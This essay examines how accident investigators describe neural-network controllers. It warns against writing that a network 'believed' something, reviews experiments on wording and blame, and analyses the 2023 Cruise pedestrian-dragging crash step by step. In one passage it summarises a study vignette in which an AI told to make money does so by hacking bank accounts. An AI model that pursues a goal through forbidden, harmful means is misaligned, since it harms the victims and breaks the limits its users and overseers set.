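In accident analysis, writing that a network "believed" something can produce a circular explanation, which is a bigger problem than implying that the network has a mind. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian, and the investigator writes that the car "believed the road was clear". If the only evidence is that the car kept going, the investigator has inferred the belief from the command and then used it to explain the command, so the sentence adds no information about the process model even though it looks like a finding.

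### Do the words shift blame?

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, warns that people who talk about a self-driving car's "poor judgment" may overlook the responsibility of its developers, company or operators. It also says that the effects of human-like descriptions still need controlled research. Three experiments comparing such descriptions with plainer ones have had mixed results.

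Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, told about 320 people how an AI system had helped to produce an artwork. Some read about a tool that a human artist used, and others read about an AI artist. Those who read about an AI artist assigned less responsibility to the human artist (t = −3.38) and more to both the AI (t = 2.59) and the technologist who had created the learning algorithm (t = 3.16). These differences were modest but noticeable, at roughly 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations.

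Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, used a case closer to an accident report. They gave 122 students a short story about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose dangerous medical advice put several people in hospital and led to a death. In one version, the AI "tried" to give accurate advice based on what it "knew". In the other, a company had designed it to give advice based on the company's data. The students then rated each party's responsibility from 1 to 100:

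| Party | AI described as an agent | AI described as an instrument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| The company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| The patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

These averages are almost the same. Petersen and Almor found an effect only in statistical models that let it vary with a student's experience with AI. In those models, students with little experience held the AI more responsible when the story described it as an agent. The agent wording also reduced the company's responsibility in the models, although the company's raw average was slightly higher with that wording. This is weak evidence that wording matters for inexperienced readers.

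The largest experiment found that describing AI in human-like wording made little or no difference to how people ranked responsibility for harm or to their other opinions about AI. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) analysed responses from 815 people in the United States. Of these, 718 read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems, in either human-like or plain wording. Before and after reading, they ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility for harm in short scenarios. The other 97 read articles about the dangers of AI, and their views did change, so the survey could detect a shift.

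However, Hou and colleagues varied the wording of the background reading, not of the scenarios that people judged. Their result shows that human-like language in one text has little immediate influence on how people judge a different case, but not what happens when the accident account itself uses that language. None of the three experiments tested the word "believed" on its own or used a full accident report.

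Readers may also credit an AI with foresight whatever verbs the report uses. In one experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. On average, they rated the AI's ability to foresee the outcome at 67.9 and the user's at 38.1. How much people blame an AI also seems to depend on the details of the case. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) cites one study in which people blamed an automated driver less when it and a human driver had both made mistakes, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more.

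An investigator therefore can't assign responsibility correctly just by choosing verbs carefully. The report has to name the people responsible for safety and describe what they did. The better reason to avoid "believed" is that it leaves out information engineers need, such as which value was wrong and when.

### Three meanings of "believes"

An analyst who writes that a controller "believes" something could mean at least three things. How well each meaning works depends on the controller:

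| Meaning of "it believes X" | Thermostat | Tracked object list | Policy network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It holds a value that means X | Yes, for the temperature | Yes, for every labelled field | Only if someone finds the value |
| Treating it as if it believed X predicts its behaviour | Yes, but so does its rule | Yes, but the list is more exact | Often, but many beliefs fit |
| Something inside it represents X and guides its commands | In a very limited way | Largely | Unknown without tests |

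"Believes" is harmless as shorthand for a stored value if the writer can replace it with a variable, a value and a time. "The thermostat believes the room is at 17 °C" means that its temperature reading is 17 °C or, in an old mechanical thermostat, that a metal strip has bent by a certain amount. Statements about a tracked object list are just as easy to translate, but the list has many fields, and the shorthand can hide which one the writer means. In the Tempe crash, for example, "the software believed she was a bicycle" would describe the label the software gave the woman but not the path it predicted for her, which mattered more. For a policy network with no known variables, the writer has nothing to replace "believes" with.

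Another meaning treats belief as a way of predicting behaviour. In a 1979 essay, *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy argued that even a thermostat can have beliefs, such as that the room is too cold. He thought such descriptions were easiest to define for simple machines but most useful for systems whose workings people don't fully know. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called a similar approach the intentional stance. For instance, a player who knows nothing about a chess computer's program can assume that it wants to win and knows the position, and so expect it to take an undefended queen.

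Dennett contrasted this with predicting from a system's design or from its physics, and noted that people usually turn to the physics when something breaks. Investigators have reason to be wary, because they study cases in which the expected behaviour didn't happen. They can always keep assuming the controller was rational by attributing a false belief to it. If a car drives into a pedestrian, it may have believed that the road was clear, or that the pedestrian would step aside. As with the braking network's friction, investigators can't tell which from the command alone.

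The intentional stance is still useful for suggesting tests. "The network braked as if the road were dry" describes a pattern, and an investigator can check whether it holds on other roads. The words "as if" limit the claim to behaviour. Petersen and Almor note that, on some theories, people treat a machine as an agent because they lack a better way to predict it. An investigator with the network's weights and logs often has one.

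### When an internal value resembles a belief

The remaining meaning is a claim about what is inside the controller. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for deciding whether a representation inside a large language model is belief-like:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about things the model should get right.
- **Coherence:** its values fit together. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false.
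- **Uniformity:** the same method of decoding it works across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model uses it to produce its output, in the way that a person would use a belief.

Each criterion is a matter of degree. Herrmann and Levinstein wrote the criteria for language models, so using them for a brake controller extends their original scope, but the reasons behind them still apply fairly well.

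Investigators need evidence that a value is usually accurate, even though they are usually looking for a false one. A value can be false only if it is about something, and a record of usually being right is good evidence of what it is about. If a number inside a network is high for half of all clear roads and half of all blocked ones, a high number on a blocked road isn't a mistaken report that the road is clear, because the number has no established connection with whether a road is blocked.

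A probe's accuracy alone is not enough, as Herrmann and Levinstein showed in earlier work. They examined probes that seemed to detect whether a language model represented a sentence as true. When they added negated sentences to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences. The probes had apparently learned something that only coincided with truth in the original examples. A probe for "pedestrian ahead" could fail in the same way if most pedestrians in its training images were at crosswalks. It might detect crosswalks instead, and so miss someone crossing elsewhere.

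A thermostat meets the criteria in a very limited way. Its temperature reading is accurate and controls the heater, but it measures only one quantity, so the reading has little to be consistent with. Herrmann and Levinstein also want a belief-like representation to work for combinations of statements, and a thermostat can't represent "the room is cold and the window is open".

A tracked object list does much better. Investigators can compare its positions with the real ones, and the position field has the same meaning on every road. They can check coherence by looking for one person listed twice in different places, and they can change an entry and rerun the planner to see whether it uses the list. The list may still fail in some conditions, such as darkness, but investigators can find out which ones.

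It is an open question whether a policy network would pass any of the four tests. Suppose an investigator thinks one direction in the activations represents a pedestrian's position. The decoded position should match the real one on labelled images, and it should switch sides when the investigator mirrors the image. The same decoder should work by day and at night, and changing the decoded value should change the command, as in the interventions described earlier. If the value passes all four tests, it is reasonable to call it belief-like, but the investigator still has to establish what the value was just before the crash. Passing wouldn't show that the network understands what a pedestrian is or bears any responsibility for pedestrians.

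### What a confidence score means

Many perception networks output a percentage with each label, and it is tempting to write that the network was "87% sure". The percentage usually comes from a formula called softmax, which converts the network's raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the raw score for class i, pᵢ is the resulting share, and the sum covers all the classes. Doubling every raw score shows why the result need not be a degree of belief:

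| Class | Raw score | Share | Doubled score | New share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| bicycle | 2 | 66.5% | 4 | 86.7% |
| pedestrian | 1 | 24.5% | 2 | 11.7% |
| other | 0 | 9.0% | 0 | 1.6% |

"Bicycle" gets the highest percentage either way. A network with doubled scores would label each image as the original does and make the same mistakes, but it would appear much more confident. We therefore can't use accuracy to decide which set of percentages to trust.

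The investigator has to compare the percentages with how often the labels are right. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest judging degrees of belief by a strictly proper scoring rule, under which stating the true probability gives the best average result. One such rule, the Brier score, can be written as a penalty of (1 − x)² if the label is right and x² if it is wrong, where x is the stated probability. Suppose 67% of the objects that get this output really are bicycles. Stating 87% gives an average penalty of 0.67 × 0.13² + 0.33 × 0.87² = 0.26, while stating 67% gives 0.22. So 67% is the better probability to state, even though both networks choose the same label.

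Softmax also divides 100% among the listed classes for any input. If someone in a wheelchair crosses the road and no listed class fits, the shares still add up to 100%. The output looks coherent because the formula guarantees that total.

Even an accurate percentage may not function as a belief in the car. If the planner uses only the winning label, it issues the same command at 51% as at 99%, so the percentage fails the criterion of use. The investigator should report the percentage as a score, state how often labels with such scores were correct in similar conditions, and say whether the planner used the score.

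### Why did it make sense at the time?

According to the CAST slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, the analyst should record both each component's process-model flaws and the contextual reasons for its behaviour. When the component is a person, these reasons are often the most useful part. Joel Parker Henderson's *Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST)*, a summary of Leveson's CAST handbook, describes this step as asking why people thought what they did was the right thing to do at the time.

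Leveson gives an example of what this question can reveal. Accident reports often find that someone noticed a problem beforehand but did not report it through the official system, and they recommend reminding staff to use it. But staff may avoid the system because nobody answered their earlier reports or because they fear punishment. An investigator who learns this would instead recommend answering reports and protecting the people who send them.

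The question assumes that the controller had goals, weighed what it knew, and found the action reasonable. An investigator can't assume this about a network. Some driving policies do produce written reasons, but as the tests described earlier showed, the text may have little influence on the path. Simply dropping the question would lose something valuable, though, because it stops investigators from treating an action as inexplicable just because it ended badly. Three narrower questions can replace it:

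1. What input did the network receive, and which of its internal values are known?
2. In what training conditions would the same command have scored well?
3. Why did the people who trained, tested and approved the network expect it to be safe in these conditions?

The network that braked too late on a wet road received an image of an obstacle 35 metres away, and it has no known internal value for friction. Braking at that distance would have scored well in training, because every training road was dry. The investigator would ask the developers why they included no wet roads, and the managers why they allowed the car to drive in rain.

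Asking about training shows how an unsafe command could come from a process that was working as its designers intended, but not why the network braked when it did. Sometimes the command would have scored badly in every training condition, which is also worth reporting because it suggests that the network never learned the task properly.

Henderson's summary lists "should have" and "could have" as signs of hindsight bias, and these phrases also cause trouble in writing about networks. "The network should have recognised the pedestrian" states a requirement but doesn't explain why the network failed to meet it. It would be more useful to give the requirement the developers set, if any, and the test results they had when they released the car.

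### Rules for wording

The handbook keeps a controller's beliefs out of the context of an unsafe control action. When Leveson and Thomas complete a scenario, they start from the true state, add the information the controller received, and then explain how that state could have led to that information. The same order works for a network. Some of the figures in these examples are invented.

1. State the true condition first.
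   - Before: "The autobrake wrongly believed that the aircraft had stopped."
   - After: "The aircraft was still rolling down the runway. The brake computer's value for its speed was zero."

2. Name the variable and the time.
   - Before: "The car thought she was a bicycle and didn't realise she was crossing."
   - After: "The woman was crossing the road. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the software's label for her was 'bicycle', and its predicted path for her followed the next lane."

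3. Mark what the investigators inferred, and give the evidence.
   - Before: "The network saw the pedestrian but ignored him."
   - After: "A pedestrian was 30 metres ahead. Investigators inferred from a probe that the network's activations contained his position. The probe was right on 94 of 100 test images from similar conditions. Changing the decoded position did not change the brake command."

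4. Write "not established" where no internal value is known.
   - Before: "The network believed that it had room to stop."
   - After: "The car needed 58 metres to stop on the wet road. The network started braking 35 metres from the obstacle. Internal estimate of friction or stopping distance: not established."

5. Report a score as a score.
   - Before: "The network was 87% sure that the object was a bicycle."
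   - After: "The object was a pedestrian. The network's score for 'bicycle' was 0.87. In tests at night, 67% of objects with scores close to this were bicycles."

6. Attribute decisions to the people who made them.
   - Before: "The car decided that the risk was acceptable."
   - After: "A pedestrian was in the car's path. The developers had set the software to brake only for scores above 0.9, and the score for 'pedestrian' was 0.8."

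"Not established" should come with a reason. The company may have deleted the weights, the investigators may not have looked, or they may have tried several probes without success. Deleted weights are not evidence about whether the network had a process model. Failed probes are some evidence against a simple internal value, but they don't show that the network had no process model.

### Can anyone still read the report?

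These rules can make sentences longer. The sentence about the autobrake grew from nine words to seventeen. In a long report, the extra words could hide the main findings from managers, lawyers and bereaved families. Writers who try to avoid human-like verbs also tend to write awkward passives. In the instrument version of Petersen and Almor's story, for example, a recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I.", which is clumsier than "Dr. A.I. recommended" and doesn't explain the cause any better.

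Writers can use short, active verbs such as "labelled", "predicted", "commanded" and "braked" for outputs that a log can show. "Ignored", "realised" and "decided" need more care because each implies something about how the controller got from its input to its command. "Ignored", for instance, implies that the information reached the controller, which then disregarded it.

A report can also keep "believed" as a defined term. An investigator might write near the start that "the tracker believed X" means its object list contained X at the stated time. The summary can then use the short form, as long as the detailed findings give the variable, the time and the evidence. This works for a brake computer or an object list because readers can look up the value. If a policy network has no known internal value for the term to refer to, even the summary should describe what the network did.

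## The 2023 Cruise crash in San Francisco, analysed step by step

On the night of 2 October 2023, a woman in San Francisco was crossing 5th Street against the pedestrian signal when a Nissan hit her and threw her into the next lane. A driverless car operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), was coming up that lane. The car braked, hit her, ran over her and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later, it began to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

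Most of the public facts come from a filing by Cruise (2024), which contains a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical annex by the engineering firm Exponent. Cruise hired both firms, and Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include GM as well as Cruise. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and much of the annex's description of the software is blacked out in the released version. Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) combines the two documents into one timeline. Koopman recommends assuming that they present Cruise as favourably as possible.

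The crash is still a good test, because Cruise's software passed labelled values from one part to the next and Exponent could read many of them. The software included a deep-learning model that predicted how other road users would move, but its output had a defined meaning. An investigator can fill in the process-model part of a CAST analysis in this order:

1. State the unsafe command and the true conditions.
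2. List the values that the command depended on.
3. Compare each recorded value with the true one.
4. Find the route by which they diverged.
5. Identify the people who set the assumptions.

An investigator who starts with the values instead will probably pick the most obvious error. In this crash, that is the software's failure to keep labelling the woman as a pedestrian, but that failure does not explain why the car dragged her.

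### Two unsafe commands

These are the main events, in seconds before or after the Cruise car hit her:

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, when the car is 21.5 feet from where it will hit her |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
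| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The record contains two unsafe control actions. The software commanded braking too late when a pedestrian had landed in the car's lane, and it commanded a pullover when the pedestrian was under the car. These actions need separate entries because they depended on different values.

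The Cruise car braked late because its software predicted, when the Nissan hit the woman, that neither of them would enter the car's path. The software had compared each predicted path with the car's own, but Exponent found that it never considered a collision between the Nissan and the woman. Their paths had been consistent with such a collision since 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. The software's assumed dynamics omitted this possibility, probably from the beginning.

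Exponent calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before impact would have avoided the pedestrian completely. The Nissan had hit her 2.1 seconds before that point, so the car would have had time to stop if its software had braked for a collision in the next lane. Exponent nevertheless concludes that the car might have hit her even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's collision. This is hard to reconcile with its own calculation, and Koopman argues that it was physically possible for the car to stop in time. The process model only had to allow for the possibility that she would end up in the car's lane, even though nobody could have predicted exactly where she would land.

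Koopman also criticises the car for accelerating from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane, before the Nissan hit her. The process model correctly predicted that she would be out of the way in time, so his criticism applies to the control algorithm, which allowed the car to accelerate towards a pedestrian based on a prediction. California law requires drivers to slow down or otherwise take care when they approach someone in a crosswalk.

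### The values behind the pullover

After a collision, Cruise's software could command an emergency stop, which would have kept the car where it was, or an "outermost lane stop", which moves the car out of traffic to the edge of the road. It chose between them by estimating the severity of the collision from what the car had hit, which side of the car had hit it, and other values that are redacted in the released annex. For an outermost lane stop, the software also had to determine whether the car was already in an acceptable place.

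| Value | In the software | In reality | Basis for the software's value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has there been a collision? | Yes | Yes | Exponent's finding |
| Type of object | Vulnerable road user | Pedestrian | Inferred from the design |
| Place of impact | Side of the car | Front of the car | Exponent's finding |
| Is this an acceptable place to stop? | No | Yes, the car was in the outermost lane | Exponent's finding |
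| Is anyone under the car? | No value reported | Yes | Not established |

The collision software assigned the woman the correct object type, vulnerable road user, even though the software had stopped recognising her as a pedestrian. Cruise had designed the collision software to treat everything except motor vehicles and other large objects as a vulnerable road user, including objects with no label. Exponent therefore rules out the intermittent classification as a cause of the pullover. The missing label does not meet one of the three conditions for a process-model flaw, because the pullover command did not depend on it.

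The last row describes the software after the impact, when it neither classified nor tracked the woman or her legs. The public record doesn't show that it had any variable for a person under the car, so we can't conclude that it registered that nobody was there.

Cruise's own description went wrong here. The Autopian reproduces a chart of answers that Cruise had prepared for the media, one of which was that the car "detected the pedestrian at all times". This may be defensible if "detected" means only that some sensor picked her up. Exponent's findings, with a few times from Koopman's timeline, show why an investigator should also report what the software did with the sensor data:

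| Period | Classified as a pedestrian | Tracked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From 38 seconds before impact until just after the Nissan hit her | Yes | Yes |
| From about 2 to 0.3 seconds before impact | Intermittently | Intermittently |
| Last 0.3 seconds before impact | No | Not accurately, as an unknown object |
| After impact | No | No, although the software briefly detected her legs |

### Why the software recorded a side impact

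When the collision software detects an impact, it works out the location from the objects that the car was tracking just beforehand, using lidar, which measures distances with laser light. As the car reached the woman, most of her body was out of the lidar sensors' view because, as Koopman notes, the car itself was in the way. The sensors had a clear view only of one leg, which was bent up and out towards the next lane. The object's tracked position didn't match the woman's actual position, and the software placed her at the side of the car.

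The car's cameras captured correct feedback about the pedestrian, although this looks like missing feedback, one of the four routes to a process-model flaw. Images from just before the impact show her in front of the car, and the left-side camera had her feet and lower legs in view from the impact until the car came to rest. The software didn't turn this feedback into a correct position for her. The released annex doesn't show whether the collision software received anything from the cameras.

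The investigator should record both ways the process model became inaccurate, with times. Lidar feedback was missing at the moment of impact. In the 1.8 seconds between the impact and the pullover, a camera provided correct feedback, but the software did not interpret it correctly.

The tracker may also have had a flaw in its assumed dynamics. Koopman writes that the car acted in a way consistent with "forgetting" the woman. The record shows that the software lost track of her. Someone who was a few feet away a second ago is almost certainly still nearby, so a tracker could have kept her on its list with a growing range of possible positions, which would soon have included the space under the car. It is not established whether Cruise's tracker did anything like this, but if it did, the car still pulled over.

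The other false value came from the map. The car was already in the outermost lane when it stopped, but the map had the wrong label for the lane's edge, so the software treated the car as still needing to move. This error was in the process model before the trip began and could affect the car's behaviour even if every sensor worked.

### Which error caused the pullover?

The next step is to correct one value at a time. Nobody has published a rerun of Cruise's software with such corrections, but Exponent's description of the design suggests what would have happened:

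| Place of impact | Edge of the lane on the map | Response | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Side (false) | Wrong | Pulls over | Record |
| Side (false) | Correct | Probably stays where it is | Inference |
| Front (true) | Wrong | Emergency stop | Inference |
| Front (true) | Correct | Emergency stop | Inference |

If this is right, correcting either of the two wrong values would have prevented the car from dragging her. But correcting the map is the less reliable fix. It would have kept the car still only because the car happened to be in the outermost lane already. If the car had hit her in the inner lane, it would have moved even with an accurate map.

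Exponent calls the false side impact the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. An analyst using CAST does not need this ranking. The rule that connected the two values deserves equal attention, because it allowed the car to drive away after hitting a vulnerable road user, as long as the impact was on the side. A person hit by the side of a car can also end up under its wheels. Exponent concludes that an attentive human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without checking. The report should therefore list a fault in the control algorithm alongside the flaws in the process model.

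Cruise's recall supports this diagnosis but doesn't confirm its details. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 units of its driverless software and estimates that all had the defect, which suggests a design problem rather than one faulty car. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) quotes Cruise's statement that, with the updated software, the car would have stayed stationary. It doesn't specify whether the update changed the estimate of the impact location, the rule for moving, or both. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* for the same recall, the cause field contains only "NR", as it did for Waymo's collisions with the pickup.

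A false value may also have ended the dragging. As the woman's body resisted the car's motion, the rotation of the left rear wheel stopped matching that of the others. The software then entered what Cruise calls a degraded state, defined as the car having one or more lasting failures. Exponent found no hardware failure that could have contributed to the crash. The car therefore seems to have stopped because its software registered a fault in the car, not a person. This value was probably wrong, but it isn't a process-model flaw in the sense used here, because it led to a safe command. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

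### The people who set the assumptions

The design reveals several assumptions, but the record contains much less about why anyone made them, because both firms left Cruise's wider safety practices out of their investigations.

- **The designers of the collision software** relied on objects' tracked positions just before an impact to locate it. It is not established whether they had tested this with someone lying close to the bumper.
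- **The people who wrote the stopping rules** treated it as acceptable for the car to move after some collisions with vulnerable road users. Koopman suggests that they may have been under pressure because Cruise's cars had repeatedly stopped and blocked traffic. He offers this as something one can imagine, so a report should mark it as an inference.
- **The people responsible for the map** released it with the wrong label. Who checked it, and how, is not established.
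- **Cruise's managers** let the car operate without a safety driver and without a rule that a person must approve any movement after a crash.

Koopman also quotes Cruise staff who called it "unrealistic" to expect the car to keep track of a pedestrian in a crash like this. They were defending the car after the crash, so their remarks are only weak evidence of what the designers assumed beforehand.

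Remote assistants in Arizona were another controller in the loop. They were connected to the car's video and audio within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. Notes from a Cruise meeting the next morning seem to attribute the pullover to the assistants, who had described the crash as a "minor collision". This is very unlikely, because the car began moving again 0.05 seconds after it stopped, and Cruise later told California's Department of Motor Vehicles that the assistants gave input only after the car's final stop.

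The assistants' own process model is harder to establish. According to a Cruise employee's notes, one assistant saw the woman land on the car's hood and heard the bumps, and another saw the car pulling over. Quinn Emanuel couldn't interview either of them, and Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation never determined exactly what the team saw.

The next day, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and chief operating officer, Gil West, decided that the data didn't justify grounding the fleet until the cars could better detect pedestrians underneath them. The safety and engineering teams had asked whether to do this. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". The decision can't explain a crash that had already happened, but it belongs in the analysis of the remaining risk. Both men knew about the detection limitation, so if their process model had a flaw, it was probably in how likely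 or how serious they thought another such crash would be.

### The same crash with a single network

A hypothetical car has the same sensors and map as the Cruise car and gives the same commands at the same moments, but it has no tracker, collision software or stopping rules. Instead, one policy network turns the sensor data and the map into steering, braking and acceleration. The company kept the weights and logged every input and command.

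| Entry | Cruise's car | Car with a single network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe command and true conditions | From the record | From the record |
| Feedback that was available | From the record | From the record |
| The map's label for the lane edge | From the record | From the record |
| Effect of that label on the command | Inferred from the design | Needs a replay with a corrected map |
| Value for the place of impact | "Side" | Needs internal tests |
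| Value for the woman's position | Inaccurate track, then none | Needs internal tests |
| Rule for moving after a collision | Partly from the record | No written rule; needs tests of behaviour |
| People who set the assumptions | Partly established | The people who chose the training data and scoring, and those who approved the car |

The first three rows still hold because they state facts about the street and the network's inputs, which don't depend on what the network represented. The investigator can still report that the car pulled forward with a woman underneath it, that the lidar sensors had a view of only one leg, that a camera showed her feet, and that the logged map has the wrong edge.

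The map is also the easiest thing to test. The investigator replays the crash with only the lane edge corrected. If the network now keeps the brakes on, the wrong edge influenced its command to pull over. If it still pulls over, the map error matters much less than it did in Cruise's car, even though both cars had the same map and behaved the same way.

Adding information to the network's inputs would be more useful than erasing the woman's legs from the camera images, which would probably reveal little because the network had already pulled over with them in view. The investigator could restore the lidar readings that the car's own body had blocked, or edit the images so that more of her is visible. If the network then keeps the car still, it can respond to a person in that position but needed clearer feedback. If it pulls over even with her whole body in view, missing feedback isn't enough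 to explain why it pulled over.

None of these tests shows whether the network had a value for the place of impact. For that, the investigator needs a probe, followed by changes to the activations. Three results are possible:

- The probe decodes "side". Changing this to "front" makes the network keep the brakes on, and random changes of the same size don't. The entry can then be almost the same as the one for Cruise's car.
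- The probe decodes "front", but the network pulls over anyway. The state estimate was apparently right, and the investigator should look at how the network gets from that information to a command.
- No probe works. The entry is "not established", with a list of the probes that the investigator tried.

Training the probe could be the hardest part, because collisions with pedestrians are rare. NHTSA examined 1,113 reports of conflicts between a Cruise car and a pedestrian, and only five involved a collision. A probe can't learn to recognise a person under a car from five examples. The investigator would have to stage collisions with dummies or simulate them, and the probe might then learn what a dummy looks like instead of where the person is.

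This work would probably leave some questions open. In Cruise's car, the log connects the final stop to the wheels. The network's stop at the same moment could have been a response to the wheels, to the legs in the camera image, or to the car reaching the place it was heading for. Replaying the crash with matching wheel speeds would show whether the wheels mattered. But if they did, we still wouldn't know whether the network had any information that distinguished a trapped person from a damaged wheel.

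It may also be impossible to find out why training produced a network that pulls over after a collision. Suppose the developers trained it on recordings of human drivers, many of whom moved to the side of the road after a minor bump. An investigator could report that pulling over would then have scored well in training, which makes the behaviour understandable, but couldn't tell from the recordings whether any particular examples led to this command.

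### What each analysis can recommend

Investigators have to make recommendations even if some entries remain blank. Five kinds are worth comparing:

| Recommendation | Cruise's car | Car with a single network | Depends on what the network represented? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better sensing close to the car | Supported, if the collision software uses it | Supported, if the network learns to use it | Partly |
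| Retraining | Not for classification; perhaps for tracking | Possible, but the target is uncertain | Largely |
| A separate check for a person under the car | Supported | Supported | No |
| No movement after a collision until a person approves it | Supported | Supported, if separate software enforces it | No |
| Limits on operation | Supported | Supported | No |

Better sensing alone wouldn't be enough to make up for the blocked lidar, because a camera already had the woman's legs in view and the software didn't use that information. In Cruise's car, engineers could connect a new sensor to the collision software and test whether it estimates the place of impact more accurately. In the other car, they would have to retrain the network with the new sensor, and even then couldn't assume it had learned to use the extra data.

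A detailed diagnosis is most clearly useful when deciding how to retrain a system. For Cruise's car, an investigator can advise against relying on a better pedestrian classifier, because the collision software already treated unlabelled objects as vulnerable road users. More accurate tracking close to the bumper could have helped. The investigator doesn't know whether the single network needs training in locating people, interpreting impacts or staying still afterwards. Developers could train it on many kinds of staged collision and test whether it still pulls over after one. That might work, but they wouldn't know which fault had caused the behaviour, and a different fault could remain.

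A separate check avoids the problem. Ordinary software could hold the brakes after any impact until a sensor confirmed the space under the car was clear. Koopman similarly argues that a car shouldn't move until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who might be under it. The check should have its own sensor, because one that relied on the same lidar could fail at the same moment, like the wingman's monitor that used the same position reports as the network. It also shouldn't wait for a wheel to meet resistance, because in this crash the traction control system responded 3.8 seconds after the impact, when the car had already been moving for two seconds.

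The check would have its own process model, with a labelled value such as "space under car: clear". If the car logged this value, an investigator could fill in at least one entry without a probe, even for a car with a single network.

**A changed rule for moving** is simpler still. After any collision that might involve a person, the car would stay where it was until a human had checked the scene. This would have worked for Cruise's car even though the place of impact and the map were wrong, because the software had correctly detected a collision. The car with a single network needs separate software to detect the impact and lock the brakes, but that software doesn't need to know which side of the car was hit.

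The rule carries risks, because a stationary car can block an ambulance and another vehicle may run into it. Cruise's remote assistants connected within five seconds, so the delay could often be short. But assistants can be wrong, as the one in Austin was about the school bus. The designers should therefore decide which images an assistant must check before releasing the brakes. In this crash, the essential view was from the left side camera, but the first video the car sent the assistants covered only three seconds around the collision.

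**Limits on operation** depend least on the diagnosis. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests that a safety driver in the car could have prevented the dragging. Safety drivers can be looking elsewhere, as in the Tempe crash, but one who had just felt the car hit someone would be much more likely to intervene than one watching an uneventful road. Cruise paused its driverless service on 26 October 2023 and later closed the business.

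A company that intends to resume needs a test for lifting the limits, and it can again use the same test for both cars. It could stage collisions with dummies in different positions, in the dark and in daylight, and require the car to stay still every time. As with the drone, a few dozen successes would not show that failures are rare.
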